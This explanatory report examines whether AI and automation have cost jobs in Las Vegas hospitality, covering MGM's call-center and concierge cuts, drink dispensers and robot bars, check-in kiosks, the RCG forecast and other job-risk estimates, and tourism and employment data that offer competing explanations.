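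Text chat handles questions that a booking page can't answer. The guest types a request in ordinary words, and the software interprets it, then looks up the answer in the hotel's records or passes an order to another system. If a guest asks for an extra pillow, the software can send the request to housekeeping without anyone having to answer the phone, though an employee still has to deliver the pillow.

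A voice agent uses speech recognition to turn the caller's words into text, a language model to choose a reply or an action, and a synthetic voice to read the reply aloud. It can ask a follow-up question, change a reservation and confirm it in the same call, whereas older phone menus made callers press a number and could follow only a fixed script.

Some cases still go to a person, such as when the software doesn't understand the guest or the guest wants a refund that only an employee can approve. A well-designed system transfers the conversation with a summary so the guest doesn't have to start again. The remaining agents get fewer contacts, but those contacts are harder and take longer on average. If managers cut staff in proportion to the drop in contacts, they would soon have too few agents.

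Software can also speed up the agents' work. If a search tool finds a hotel's pet policy in five seconds instead of a minute, the same staff can handle more calls. The tool does not replace anyone directly, but the employer can use the time saved to improve service or to employ fewer people.

### The systems at MGM

MGM has online booking, an app and a text service it calls a digital concierge. On an investor call in February 2026, chief executive Bill Hornbuckle said that the concierge had handled a million chats in 2025 and that MGM was using AI in its guest service, according to AllMind's *MGM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. It is unclear how many of those chats involved no employee, or whether MGM also uses AI to answer the phone.

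A million chats sounds like a lot of work, but it would occupy fewer agents than one might expect. If every chat replaced a five-minute phone call:

1,000,000 chats × 5 minutes ≈ 83,000 hours a year.

At 2,000 paid hours a year, that is about 42 full-time jobs. The number could be twice as high, since agents are also paid for breaks, training and time spent waiting for calls. It could also be lower, because some guests would never have phoned with the question they typed, and employees may have finished some of the chats. The concierge would have had to save 24 minutes of paid time per chat to account for 200 lost jobs on its own.

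MGM also gave its agents a new tool, made by the software company Bloomfire, for searching information about 12 properties in one place. According to Hospitality Technology's case study, agents had been spending over an hour of each shift looking things up, and the tool cut this to under 30 minutes. Saving half an hour per eight-hour shift across 800 agents would free about as much time as 50 full-time employees work.

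The case study promotes the product, so its numbers probably reflect Bloomfire's best results. It does not mention layoffs and describes the saved time as a lighter workload and better service for guests. Still, the estimate suggests that a search tool for human agents could have saved MGM about as much labor as its AI concierge did. Together, the two tools would account for fewer than 200 jobs if the lower estimate for chats is right. Online booking could account for the rest, but MGM has not published how many phone calls it receives.

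### Where the 80% figure came from

According to Reuters, MGM's finance chief, Jonathan Halkyard, gave the figure on "a recent investor call". The *Earnings call transcript* (2025) attributes a very similar remark to Hornbuckle on MGM's call of April 30, 2025, eighteen months before the Reuters story.

Carlo Santarelli, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, had asked why MGM's payroll was growing more slowly than the raises in its labor agreements would suggest. Halkyard said that MGM had fewer full-time equivalents, a measure of total paid hours, in Las Vegas, at its regional casinos and in its corporate office, but that "we can't tie those numbers to any specific actions we've taken". Hornbuckle then added that guests were using digital services more, including for matters they used to take to a concierge or a call center. He said the digital interface was "probably carrying 80% of the traffic now,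 at least initially", along with "a small spattering" of AI that he expected to grow.

A second transcript of the call, in MarketBeat's *MGM Resorts International Q1 2025 Earnings Report* (2025), attributes the remark to the chief operating officer, Corey Sanders. This is probably a labeling error, because the same transcript also has Sanders answering a question that an analyst had asked Hornbuckle about his own trip to the United Arab Emirates. Hospitality Technology's *Are Human Concierges a Relic of the Past?* (2025) also credits Hornbuckle with the 80% remark, although its version of the quotation omits "at least initially" and the mention of AI.

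Halkyard may have repeated the figure on a later call, perhaps in summer 2026, and AI may have handled more of the traffic by then. The combined category would still include ordinary digital services such as the MGM app, the example the Review-Journal gave in 2025.

Guests who use a digital channel may still be talking to a person. At Orascom, another hotel group, staff give each guest a code that opens a WhatsApp conversation with a personal assistant, according to Hospitality Technology. Each message would count as a digital interaction, although an employee reads and answers it. Hornbuckle's words "at least initially" suggest that some MGM guests may also reach a person, starting in the app and finishing with an agent.

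The larger problem is that the figure counts interactions, while jobs depend on hours of work. Suppose guests contact a hotel 1,000 times a day. Eight hundred of those contacts are simple questions that take an agent three minutes each, and 200 are problems that take 12 minutes each. Each group takes 40 hours of work. If software answers all the simple questions, it handles 80% of the interactions but saves only half the hours.

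The saving is smaller if the app also attracts new questions. Suppose half of those 800 guests would not have phoned about the pool's opening hours. Agents would then have had only 60 hours of work before the app arrived and 40 hours afterward. The hotel could report that 80% of interactions were digital even though its agents' work had fallen by only a third.

The remark supports the union in one respect. When Santarelli asked about labor costs, Hornbuckle answered by discussing digital service, which he called "very productive". The Review-Journal understood the executives to mean that changing customer preferences had led to the reductions in concierge and call-center work. MGM has therefore come close to linking digital service with fewer jobs, but it has not attributed a specific number of layoffs to AI.

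### The concierge desks

Two days before that investor call, on April 28, 2025, MGM closed the concierge desks at six of its Las Vegas resorts. They were MGM Grand, The Signature, New York-New York, Mandalay Bay, Park MGM and Vdara, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Major corporation cuts concierge, staff at six Las Vegas Strip properties* (2025). Aria, Bellagio and The Cosmopolitan kept theirs, and Luxor had closed its desk years earlier.

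MGM called the change "streamlining" and said that it affected 34 employees, rejecting reports from concierges that the company had cut about 60 positions. It offered the affected employees other positions. A week later, the Review-Journal reported that 19 jobs had been lost and 15 people had been reassigned.

People still do some of the work. Guests at the six hotels now get help from central teams at Aria and Bellagio, according to Travel Weekly's *MGM eliminates concierge desks at six Las Vegas hotels*. MGM said guests increasingly preferred digital and phone contact to talking at a desk. A shared phone team can reduce the number of jobs without any AI, because it needs only enough people to handle the calls, while six separate desks need at least six people on duty even when no guests are asking for help.

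It makes little difference to the 19 people who lost their jobs whether an app or a colleague at Bellagio took over the work, but it matters to a union that wants to bargain over the cause. A contract clause that applies only to AI might not cover a layoff in which the company moved the work to another hotel.

### Other possible reasons for the cuts

MGM was already trying to reduce costs. In 2024 it announced a plan to raise yearly earnings by $200 million, and Halkyard expected more than $150 million of that in 2025. About 65% of the 2025 amount, or nearly $100 million, was to come from cost savings. Santarelli asked whether the slow growth in payroll was part of this effort, and Halkyard replied, "Generally, yes." A company with such a target has a reason to cut call-center jobs whether or not new software can do the work, and software makes the cuts easier.

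Tourism in Las Vegas weakened in 2025, and fewer guests would also mean fewer calls. But MGM's executives expected April 2025 to be a record hotel month on the Strip, so weak demand is a poor explanation for cuts made by then. Hornbuckle later described 2025 as difficult, and renovations at the MGM Grand kept 700 to 1,000 rooms a day out of use for most of the year. If the layoffs came in the summer or autumn, weaker demand and the closed rooms could have contributed by reducing reservations.

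A partnership with the hotel chain Marriott may also have reduced the number of calls, because guests who book an MGM room through Marriott don't need MGM's reservations agents. MGM expected 900,000 room nights from these bookings in 2025, up from 660,000 the year before. The effect on jobs must have been small. Even if each of the extra 240,000 nights had otherwise required its own ten-minute call, the calls would have taken 40,000 hours, or about 20 full-time jobs.

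Outsourcing is harder to rule out. If MGM had moved calls to an outside contractor, its own employees would have lost their jobs while other people did the same work. Neither Kinson's comments to Reuters nor MGM's remarks to investors mentioned a contractor. MGM's call records would help distinguish these explanations. If AI had replaced the agents, the number of contacts would have stayed about the same while software completed a larger share of them without an agent. If demand had fallen, there would have been fewer contacts.

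### MGM and the wider call-center industry

MGM made its cuts while call-center employment was shrinking worldwide. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call-center employment had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. MGM's 2024 cuts started about four months after the peak.

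MGM's job losses look much steeper than the global average. If it had 800 agents at the end of 2024 and laid off 200 in 2025 without replacing them, it lost a quarter of its agents in one year. The comparison is rough because the 800 may include support staff outside the call center. Employers also varied widely around the average, with some call centers still hiring while others closed.

The global decline makes the union's explanation more plausible, because a local slump in tourism could not cause a worldwide drop. It also suggests that outsourcing does not fully explain the industry's losses, since jobs that move to another country or company still count in the worldwide total. But a smaller payroll at a single employer like MGM could result from either outsourcing or automation.

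## Are robots replacing bartenders and front-desk staff in casinos?

Machines have taken over some bartending work in Las Vegas casinos, mostly through drink dispensers that guests never see. A Bellagio bartender said in 2023 that the dispensers had eliminated many positions there, but no known layoff notice or company figure shows how many. There is even less evidence that check-in kiosks have eliminated front-desk jobs.

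Reuters wrote in October 2026 that robots were replacing bartenders on casino floors, but it named no venue. A "robot bartender" can be a mechanical arm that mixes cocktails in front of customers at a themed bar. It can also be a dispenser in a service bar, the small bar, usually out of sight, where cocktail servers collect drinks for gamblers.

### Drink dispensers

A gambler on the Strip usually orders from a cocktail server, who takes the order to a service bar. A bartender there used to mix the drinks or pour them from a hand-held nozzle. With an automatic dispenser, the server enters the order and the machine measures and pours the liquor and mixers. People still supply the ice and garnishes, replace empty bottles and carry the tray.

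MGM told its employees in early 2019 that it might install these systems on the Strip. A spokesperson confirmed that the systems could reduce the number of bartenders or their hours, but said it was too early to say by how much, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM Resorts may cut some bartender, cashier jobs in Las Vegas* (2019). The Culinary Union said MGM properties had about 2,000 bartenders. MGM was trying to cut labor costs by $100 million by the end of 2020.

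*MGM Resorts to Replace Bartenders With Machines*, a post on the casino blog Vital Vegas, reported that MGM had already tested dispensers at its casinos in Massachusetts and Maryland. MGM chose the Smartender, made by the Las Vegas company Smart Bar USA. Prices started at around $30,000 for a 16-brand machine, including installation and training, according to Travel Weekly's *For hotels' bartending needs, robots are in the mix*.

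At that price the machine does not have to replace many hours of work. If it removes one eight-hour bartending shift a day:

8 hours × 365 days = 2,920 hours a year

$30,000 ÷ 2,920 hours ≈ $10.27 an hour.

The casino would recover the purchase price within a year if the bartender cost it more than $10.27 an hour in wages and benefits, which a union bartender on the Strip certainly does. This estimate leaves out repairs and, more importantly, the time servers spend making drinks. If ten servers each spend an extra 15 minutes per shift at the machine, their added work offsets two and a half of the eight hours saved.

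Joe Silva, a Culinary Union member, said the 2019 machines gave cocktail waitresses added responsibility, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Khanna, Horsford join Las Vegas unions to discuss threat of AI*. Sherie Evans Earl, a cocktail server at Mandalay Bay, had looked forward to the Smartender because she expected it to speed up service. Instead, she had to enter each order twice, once in the casino's system and once in the machine, she said in The Nevada Independent's *In Vegas casino union dispute, balancing tech and a personal touch*. Large orders sometimes took up to ten minutes, and she lost tips because many guests had left or were angry by the time she reached the floor.

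The manufacturers describe the same technology differently. James Nicol, chief executive of the rival company Easybar, told Travel Weekly that servers could get a cocktail out faster than a bottle of beer. The machine may pour that fast, but servers also have to type in the order and, at busy hours, wait behind other servers.

Because of the dispenser, members of Bartenders Local 165 can lose shifts, while servers in the allied Culinary Union take on part of the bartenders' job. The servers have had some success in getting paid for this work. Harrison (2026) reports in *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* that they documented the bartending they did at the machines and won the largest arbitration awards in the history of UNITE HERE, the Culinary Union's parent union.

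Harrison wrote that the awards made the dispensers "a losing proposition" for the companies. The article draws on the union's report and does not give the amounts or name the casinos, so it is hard to know whether any casino removed its machines. The claim is plausible, since a dispenser saves little if the casino must also pay servers for bartending.

### Robot arms

The best-known robot bar in Las Vegas is the Tipsy Robot, which opened in the summer of 2017 in the Miracle Mile Shops, a mall attached to the Planet Hollywood casino. Customers order at touchscreens and watch two mechanical arms shake and pour their drinks. The bar opened with 28 ordering kiosks, according to Maras (2017).

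A drink takes 60 to 90 seconds to make, according to Hoodline's *Las Vegas Restaurants Embrace Robot Staff Revolution* (2025). At that rate, two robot arms working without a break could make 80 to 120 drinks an hour. That is a reasonable output for one bar, but it depends on human help. Sabrina Bergman, who worked there in 2023, said in NPR's *Robots are pouring drinks in Vegas* that she reset cups the robot knocked over and topped up drinks it failed to fill. She was not worried about the robot replacing her entirely, even though the company had opened a second bar on the Strip that year.

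The Tipsy Robot still had human bartenders at the end of 2025, more than eight years after it opened. In December reviews on MapQuest's *Tipsy Robot* page, customers praised Seth, Nick, Lily and Maverick by name. Online reviews are poor evidence, however, of how many people a bar employs.

The owner told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that the robots were "entertainment — like the Bellagio fountains". Barry Fieldman, who helps run Smart Bar USA, similarly told Travel Weekly in 2019 that robot arms are slower than his dispensers because customers pay a premium to watch them work. A casino that wanted to save on labor would have little reason to buy a robot arm for a busy service bar.

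A newer robot, ADAM, pours drinks at T-Mobile Arena. Richtech Robotics, a Las Vegas company, built it with software from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Cheers to AI*, a post by Martin on NVIDIA's company blog, promoted the robot as an answer to labor shortages. An arena, which hires for events, is a different workplace from a casino floor.

| Venue | Machine | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Bellagio | Smartenders, number unpublished | Service bars |
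| Mandalay Bay | Smartender, number unpublished | Service bar |
| Planet Hollywood | Two robot arms at the Tipsy Robot | Attached shopping mall |
| The Venetian | Tipsy Robot's other location, number of arms unclear | Not specified |
| T-Mobile Arena | ADAM | Sports arena |

The entries for Bellagio and Mandalay Bay are based on workers' accounts from 2023, and the one for the Venetian comes from Hoodline, a local news site that uses AI to help write its articles. None of the machines in the table is known to be a robot arm on a casino floor. The table may well be incomplete, since neither the casinos nor the unions publish a count. In March 2024, the Bend Bulletin's *Robot manicures, cocktails and pizzas* said that robots "aren't exactly storming the Strip". Two and a half years later, Reuters called them "increasingly common", which could be true even if the number remained small.

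### Have bartenders lost jobs?

Matthew Seevers, a bartender at the Bellagio, said that the Smartenders had "pretty much eliminated a lot of our bartender positions there", according to *In Las Vegas, foodservice workers push back on spread of tech* (Guszkowski, 2023). MGM did not respond to the reporter's request for comment.

Seevers had worked at the Bellagio for about two years, so he arrived around 2021, well after MGM planned to start installing the machines. He may have seen later installations himself or heard about the earlier ones from colleagues. He also spoke of positions, and a casino can eliminate a position without dismissing anyone by moving the bartender to another bar or leaving a vacancy unfilled. That would still reduce the work available to Local 165's members, but without a layoff notice.

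The pandemic makes the staffing changes even harder to trace. Nevada closed its casinos in March 2020, about six months after the planned start of the installations. If a service bar reopened with a dispenser and no bartender, MGM could have made that change because of the machine, the lack of visitors or both. The 2019 figure of 2,000 bartenders would be a useful baseline, but there is no later count to compare it with.

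The clearest announcement of bartending machines replacing casino staff came from Massachusetts, where the Encore Boston Harbor casino said in January 2020 that it would employ fewer servers and let drink machines take over some of their jobs (GBH, 2020). The cuts had other causes too. The state's casinos were earning less than projected, and the Boston Globe columnist Shirley Leung noted that new casinos hire heavily for their opening and cut back later.

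UNITE HERE does not claim that machines have caused mass layoffs. According to Harrison, the union's September 2026 report found that most hospitality technology had changed how people work without eliminating their jobs. Because the union campaigns for protection against automation, it would have good reason to publicize large losses if it could document them, but it also has an interest in showing that its approach has worked. The union has bargained over new technology more than one hundred times in seven years, according to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology*. That total includes software and hotels across the country, so it cannot be used to estimate the number of bar machines in Las Vegas.

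Bartenders in Las Vegas have probably lost some positions and shifts to drink dispensers, judging by a worker's account and MGM's 2019 warning. No documented case supports the claim that robots are replacing them on casino floors. MGM could settle much of the question by publishing the hours its service bartenders worked before and after it installed each dispenser.

### Self-service check-in

At a check-in kiosk, a guest enters a name or reservation number, shows identification and a payment card, and receives a room key. A phone app can do the same job before the guest reaches the hotel, and some apps also unlock the door. Clerks still handle cases the software can't resolve, such as a declined card, a lost key or a request to switch from one bed to two. In Las Vegas, members of Teamsters Local 986 often do this work.

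Kiosks save the most labor in the afternoon, when most guests arrive and hotels schedule the most clerks. If 500 guests check in over three hours and each takes a clerk five minutes, the desk needs about 14 clerks working without a pause. If 40% of those guests use a kiosk or their phone instead, nine clerks are enough. At four in the morning, the hotel may need two clerks with or without kiosks. A clerk could lose an afternoon shift long before the hotel closed its desk, and part-time or on-call workers would probably lose hours first.

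NPR reported in 2023 that kiosks "have replaced people at the front desk of hotels" in Las Vegas, but it did not name a hotel or say how many jobs were affected. There is no testimony like Seevers's about the front desk, and no casino or union has publicly attributed a layoff to kiosks.

Large hotels still employ clerks. The front-desk units at Mandalay Bay, Park MGM and The Cosmopolitan covered 294 people, according to counts that the Teamsters and the NLRB published between 2024 and 2026. These workers already had their jobs when they organized, so the union's growth does not mean that the hotels added front-desk jobs. Without earlier staffing figures for the same hotels, the counts can't show whether kiosks have reduced the workforce.

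Both the Park MGM and Cosmopolitan units include lobby ambassadors, who typically greet and direct guests. At a hotel with kiosks, they may also help people use the machines, much as Bergman helped the robot. The hotel still employs someone in the lobby, but one person can look after several kiosks.

A drop in front-desk hours would also need to be compared with the number of guests. *Saved by the high rollers* (Stutz, 2026) reports that August 2026 was the 19th straight month that the Las Vegas airport had fewer passengers than a year earlier. Fewer arrivals mean fewer check-ins and fewer drinks, even at hotels that haven't bought any machines.

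### Do guests want human service?

Workers argue that automation damages the personal service that Las Vegas sells. Evans Earl said her customers wanted to be "pampered" and came to have others do things for them that they did themselves at home. Holly Lang, a cocktail waitress at the MGM Grand, told NPR that her regular guests "come for the personal interaction". In *The Coldest Check-In*, Zahir (2026) similarly argued that hotels across the United States give up the core of hospitality when they replace front-desk staff with tablets and virtual agents.

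The resorts argue that machines can improve service as well as reduce costs. Michael Mathis, then president of MGM Springfield in Massachusetts, said in 2019 that its dispensers could make 300 kinds of cocktails consistently and quickly. He said guests got better attention because employees "aren't in the back mixing drinks". Fieldman has promoted the Smartender as a way to reduce waste and cope with labor shortages. MGM's stated reason for closing concierge desks was that guests increasingly prefer digital and phone contact.

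Mathis's argument works only if the machine saves the server time. Evans Earl said it took more of her time and left her less for her guests. But dispensers do not remove human contact the way kiosks do, because a person still takes the order and brings the drink. The argument about human service is therefore stronger for front-desk clerks than for service bartenders, whom gamblers rarely meet.

There is little good evidence on whether guests prefer machines to staff. Gamblers can't choose between a drink from a dispenser and one from a bartender, and may not know which they got. People who visit the Tipsy Robot do choose a robot, but mostly for the show, and several later wrote reviews about the human staff. Kiosk use would be a better measure if guests had a real choice. Many people will use a kiosk to avoid a 30-minute line, especially if the hotel has too few clerks, so high use alone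 doesn't show that they dislike talking to a clerk.

Mehmet Erdem, who teaches hospitality at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told The Nevada Independent that hotels could not avoid new technology but needed to balance "high tech and high touch". He recalled that hotels once employed switchboard operators, whose guest-service skills were useful in other jobs. "You might eliminate the position but not the person," he said. Keeping the person depends on the hotel having another job to offer, which is less likely when visitor numbers are falling.

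The balance may also differ between hotels. Stutz reported that the Strip has been losing budget-conscious visitors while high-stakes gamblers support its revenue. Resorts that depend more on wealthy guests have a reason to keep personal service for them and send everyone else to a kiosk. Clerks at cheaper hotels would then be more exposed to automation than those at luxury resorts, even if they had the same job and union.

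## How many Las Vegas jobs are at risk, and is AI the cause of recent losses?

The consultancy RCG Economics estimated that AI and automation could affect 77,000 to 92,000 hospitality jobs in southern Nevada by 2035. That is 25% to 30% of the workforce, somewhat less than the "roughly one-third" that Reuters reported. The known casino layoffs since 2024 are tiny by comparison. Casinos made them while cutting costs and, from 2025, while losing visitors. No casino is known to have published staffing data that would show how many of the jobs were automated.

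### The RCG forecast

In *The Robot Reality*, RCG, a Las Vegas firm led by the economist John Restrepo, rated each occupation by its risk of automation and when that risk would arrive. According to a summary on the trade website Robotics and Automation News (2025), RCG rated reservations agents and call-center operators highest, at 85% to 95% in 2025 and 2026. For 2027 to 2030, RCG put front desk clerks at 65% to 75% and food-service workers at 40% to 50%.

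RCG also expected the effect to vary by type of hotel, with staff falling from 2019 levels by up to 75% at budget hotels, around 50% at full-service hotels and about 25% at luxury resorts, which sell personal service. Restrepo told Vegas PBS's *How will AI impact the future of the hospitality industry?* that some of this came from national data. Because the comparison is with 2019, jobs that hotels cut during the pandemic and never restored count toward the reductions. A luxury resort that now employs 15% fewer people than in 2019 would be more than halfway to RCG's 25%, even if it had bought no new technology.

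Neither the summary nor the interview explains how RCG got from these ratings to its total, or what separates the low estimate from the high one. The numbers suggest a simple method. RCG put Las Vegas hospitality employment at 308,000, and:

25% × 308,000 = 77,000

30% × 308,000 = 92,400.

RCG may therefore have applied two round percentages to the whole workforce instead of adding up the occupations. It also estimated that the wider economy could lose 115,500 to 138,000 jobs if the at-risk jobs disappeared. These figures are exactly one and a half times the hospitality figures, so if the hospitality figures are too high, these are too high by the same proportion.

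The figure of 308,000 is reasonable. DETR (2026), the state employment department, counted 1,176,800 total jobs in metropolitan Las Vegas in July 2026, and 308,000 is 26% of that, the same share that RCG gave for tourism. The Nevada Resort Association's *Impact of Gaming in Nevada* gives 365,800 leisure and hospitality jobs statewide in fiscal year 2024. 92,000 would be a third of the workforce only if Las Vegas had 276,000 hospitality jobs. Reuters may have used a narrower count or rounded 30% up to a third.

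Neither the summary nor the interview names a sponsor for the report. Restrepo called it "a wake-up call" and argued for public spending on retraining, which he estimated would cost $750 million to $1 billion over ten years. That is about $8,000 to $11,000 each for 92,000 people. He also cited a national figure that 77% of jobs in AI require at least a master's degree, so the money would not move many hotel clerks into those jobs.

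Some press coverage exaggerated the forecast. The British newspaper The Independent, in *Welcome to robot Vegas*, reported that 80% to 95% of hospitality jobs could be at risk by the end of the following year. Those percentages were RCG's ratings for four occupations, including call-center operators and data-entry staff. MGM, the state's largest employer, had just over 800 customer support agents in late 2024, so these occupations can account for only a small part of the 77,000. Most would have to come from larger groups such as food service, where RCG rated the risk much lower.

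### Older and larger estimates

Before RCG's report, the usual estimate was that 38% to 65% of Las Vegas jobs could be automated by about 2035. The upper end comes from Johannes Moenius, a researcher at the University of Redlands in California, who told a Nevada conference that 65% of the city's jobs could be automated within 15 to 20 years, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Robots are coming after Las Vegas jobs, experts say* (2017). It is unclear which study produced the 38%.

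The Nevada Independent converted the range into 500,000 to 860,000 jobs, out of 1.3 million in Las Vegas in 2018. The 1.3 million figure looks too high for payroll jobs, since DETR's highest count on record was 1,176,800, in July 2026, so it may include self-employed people. The range also includes jobs that machines could only partly take over, and it covers every industry, so it can't be compared directly with RCG's figure for hospitality.

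In October 2026, CJS Automation ranked Nevada first among the states for jobs at risk from automation. CJS is a British company that sells parts for industrial automation, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. International Business Times' *Nevada Faces The Highest Automation Job Risk* (2026) reported that CJS classed 48.79% of Nevada's jobs as high-risk, compared with 41.47% nationally. The article noted that the ranking measures exposure and does not predict layoffs.

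CJS's result is very close to the 48.4% that an earlier ranking, *US Cities With the Most Workers at Risk of Automation*, gave Nevada. That ranking counted every job in an occupation with an automation score of 0.7 or higher, and CJS probably used a similar cutoff. The Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne popularized such scores with their 2017 estimates of how easily computers could take over each occupation. If both rankings used the same older scores, CJS's adds little new evidence about what AI can do.

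| Estimate | Jobs it covers | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|
| RCG Economics | Southern Nevada hospitality | 25% to 30% |
| University of Redlands | All Las Vegas jobs | 65% |
| Range in The Nevada Independent | All Las Vegas jobs, in part or in full | 38% to 65% |
| CJS Automation | All Nevada jobs | 48.79% |
| ChamberofCommerce.org | All Las Vegas jobs | 15.8% |

The last estimate, from a website for small businesses, covers only AI. It came to nearly 162,000 jobs, according to Vegas Inc's *Job disruptions to be expected as AI advances*. The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, placed Nevada among the states least exposed to AI. It expected service workers in the tourist corridor to avoid most of the changes, according to Solis's *Nevada among states with least exposure to automation by AI*.

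That study predates the chatbots that call centers now use, and its conclusion may no longer hold. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) notes renewed concern that earlier forecasts understated the range of occupations exposed. Still, the distinction between AI and other machines matters in Las Vegas. A drink dispenser can take work from a bartender without any AI, and that effect would count in RCG's estimate but not in one limited to AI.

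### How the method changes the answer for waiters

Nevada has 42,520 waiters and waitresses, and the number of those jobs at risk depends heavily on the scoring method. CJS scored whole occupations, so when it classed waiting tables as high-risk, it counted all 42,520 jobs, including those at restaurants that would never replace their staff.

RCG's rating of 40% to 50% for food-service workers gives a much lower number, about 17,000 to 21,000 waiters, if it means the share of jobs at risk. But the rating could also mean the share of a waiter's tasks that a machine could do, or the probability that the whole occupation will be automated. Each would imply a different effect on employment.

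Other studies score the individual tasks in a job. A waiter takes orders, carries food, handles payment, clears tables and deals with complaints. A tablet can take the order and the payment but can't carry the plates. Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019), writing for Brookings, found that machines could do an average of 55% of the tasks in jobs that require less than a bachelor's degree. If that average held for waiters, a study that counts only jobs with at least 70% of their tasks exposed would classify no waiters as high-risk.

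A third study could convert the tasks into hours. If all tasks took the same time, 55% of the work of 42,520 waiters would equal about 23,400 full-time jobs. That figure would overstate the possible cuts, because the time is saved a few minutes at a time. A tablet may save a waiter two minutes at each table, but the restaurant still needs enough people to carry the food when several orders are ready at once.

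### Why "at risk" does not predict layoffs

All of these studies assess whether a machine could do the work, not whether an employer will find it worth buying. Moenius himself told KNPR in 2017 that being able to use a robot for a job doesn't mean anyone will.

Call centers are an early test of RCG's ratings because RCG placed the risk to these jobs in 2025 and 2026. MGM's reported layoffs of around 200 people in 2025 would be about a quarter of its agents, and call-center employment worldwide has fallen by about 5% from its peak. Both figures are far below RCG's 85%. The ratings could still accurately describe what the software can do, but they would have been a poor forecast of layoffs over those two years.

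Jobs can also disappear without layoffs. If RCG's high estimate came true evenly over ten years, southern Nevada would lose 9,200 hospitality jobs a year, or 3% of the total. Suppose one in five hospitality workers leaves their job each year, an invented rate but not an extreme one for the industry. Casinos would then have about 61,600 vacancies a year and could make the whole reduction by leaving one in seven unfilled. No one would be laid off, but first casino jobs would be harder to find.

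### Jobs and visitors since 2024

Las Vegas had 38.5 million visitors in 2025, nearly 8% fewer than in 2024, according to the Las Vegas Convention and Visitors Authority. Applied Analysis, a consultancy that studies tourism for the authority, puts the totals at 41.7 million for 2024 and 42.5 million for 2019. The slump continued into 2026, with the airport reporting fewer passengers each month than a year earlier. Hospitality workers blamed tariffs, high gas prices and the cost of living, according to ABC News' *Vegas workers say they have been hit by tourism slump* (2026).

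A fall in visitors of this size could eliminate far more jobs than all the known layoffs. If hospitality employment fell in proportion to visitors, Las Vegas would lose about 23,600 of its 308,000 jobs. The real effect should be smaller, because a hotel needs some staff however many guests it has. Employment also depends on how much visitors spend, and they spent a record amount in 2024 although there were fewer of them than in 2019.

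Las Vegas lost thousands of jobs toward the end of 2025, and leisure and hospitality had some of the largest losses statewide, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. David Schmidt, the state's chief economist, named only construction and finance as industries with "more sustained job loss". In July 2026, total employment in Las Vegas was 9,900 higher than a year earlier. Nevada lost 3,000 leisure and hospitality jobs that month, according to DETR, though the state's total employment grew.

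A record number of jobs in Las Vegas therefore doesn't mean casino workers are safe. Professional services and health care led the state's growth, each growing by more than 4% in a year. If a casino cuts a valet's job and a hospital hires a nurse, the total number of jobs stays the same, but the valet can't easily move into nursing.

Nevada's unemployment rate fell over the same period, from 5.2% in July 2025 to 5.0% a year later, according to DETR. It reached 4.7% in September 2026, which the Nevada Governor's Office's *Governor Lombardo Releases Statement on Nevada's September Employment Numbers* (2026) called the lowest since before the pandemic. In October the rate was still 4.7% statewide and was 4.9% in metropolitan Las Vegas, according to Focal News' *Nevada's jobless rate stays at 4.7% in October* (2026).

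The unemployment rate can fall even when fewer people are working, because it leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for a job, such as a laid-off bartender who retires early. In July 2026, the number of Nevadans with jobs fell by 2,975, but the rate dropped by a tenth of a percentage point because the number looking for work also fell, by 2,102.

Schmidt said that Nevada's unemployment had less to do with layoffs than with people moving to the state, entering the workforce or returning to it (Mueller, 2026, *Nevada has lots of new jobs. Why is unemployment still so high?*). Restrepo added that a tourism economy always has a lot of people between jobs. This is fairly good evidence against mass displacement across Nevada so far, but weak evidence about small occupations, because the state's unemployment figures rely on a survey of only about 800 Nevada households, too few to show the loss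 of 200 call-center jobs.

### Competing explanations for the casino cuts

The layoffs casinos confirmed in 2024 and early 2025 were small. The Rio reduced its staff in August 2024. The Venetian and Palazzo laid off fewer than 50 people three months later, and Resorts World cut a similar number in March 2025, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. At the time, the Culinary Union and Bartenders Local 165 had seen no significant reductions among their nearly 60,000 members.

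Weak tourism does not explain the first of these cuts well, because the Rio and the Venetian made them in a year of record visitor spending. It better explains the later ones, since visitor numbers and hotel occupancy were both down in the first three months of 2025 from a year earlier. An unnamed casino executive told the newspaper that there were fewer visitors, that they had less to spend, and that casinos had to adjust their expenses.

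Cost-cutting could explain both periods. Amanda Belarmino, who teaches hospitality at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, said casinos had been trying to run with fewer staff since the late-2000s recession. New union contracts had also raised wages. The executive called the cuts "right-sizing post-COVID" and said the largest savings came from managers and supervisors. Most of the people who left the Venetian and Palazzo held such jobs, which kiosks and chatbots were not designed to replace.

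Automation is a more plausible cause of job losses at call centers, concierge desks and service bars, where casinos have installed technology that does part of the work. Even there, its effect can be hard to separate from the other causes. For example, a casino hotel that has had check-in kiosks for years might cut clerks only when a slump reduces the number of guests, then not rehire them when business recovers, partly because the kiosks can do some of their work.

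Outsourcing is the hardest to see in the public figures. If a casino hires a cleaning contractor, the cleaners' jobs are usually counted under professional and business services instead of leisure and hospitality. Hospitality employment then falls, even if the same number of people are cleaning the same rooms. Some of the recent growth in business services could have come from outsourcing, but the published totals don't show how much.

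### The data that would separate the causes

The most useful measure would be paid staff hours per occupied room in each department. A hypothetical resort that fills 2,000 rooms a night and pays for 16,000 hours of work a day uses eight hours per room. If it fills 8% fewer rooms and cuts hours by 8%, it still uses eight hours per room, and weaker demand is enough to explain the cut. If it cuts hours by 15% instead, it uses about 7.4 hours per room, and something other than demand must explain the difference.

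That measure alone would not identify AI as the cause. Casinos were already using machines to reduce staff on the gambling floor before the recession, long before chatbots. The resort would also have to publish its contractors' hours, to rule out outsourcing, and the date each department installed new technology. If front-desk hours per arriving guest fell soon after one hotel installed kiosks, but not at a similar hotel without them, the kiosks would be the likely cause.

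No casino company is known to have published such figures. The closest public source is the Nevada Gaming Control Board's annual *Gaming Abstract*, which lists employee numbers by department for the state's larger casinos. It combines the casinos in each area, so it can show a long-term decline in staffing but not how staffing changed at one hotel after it bought a machine. Unions could collect part of the evidence by comparing members' schedules before and after an installation.

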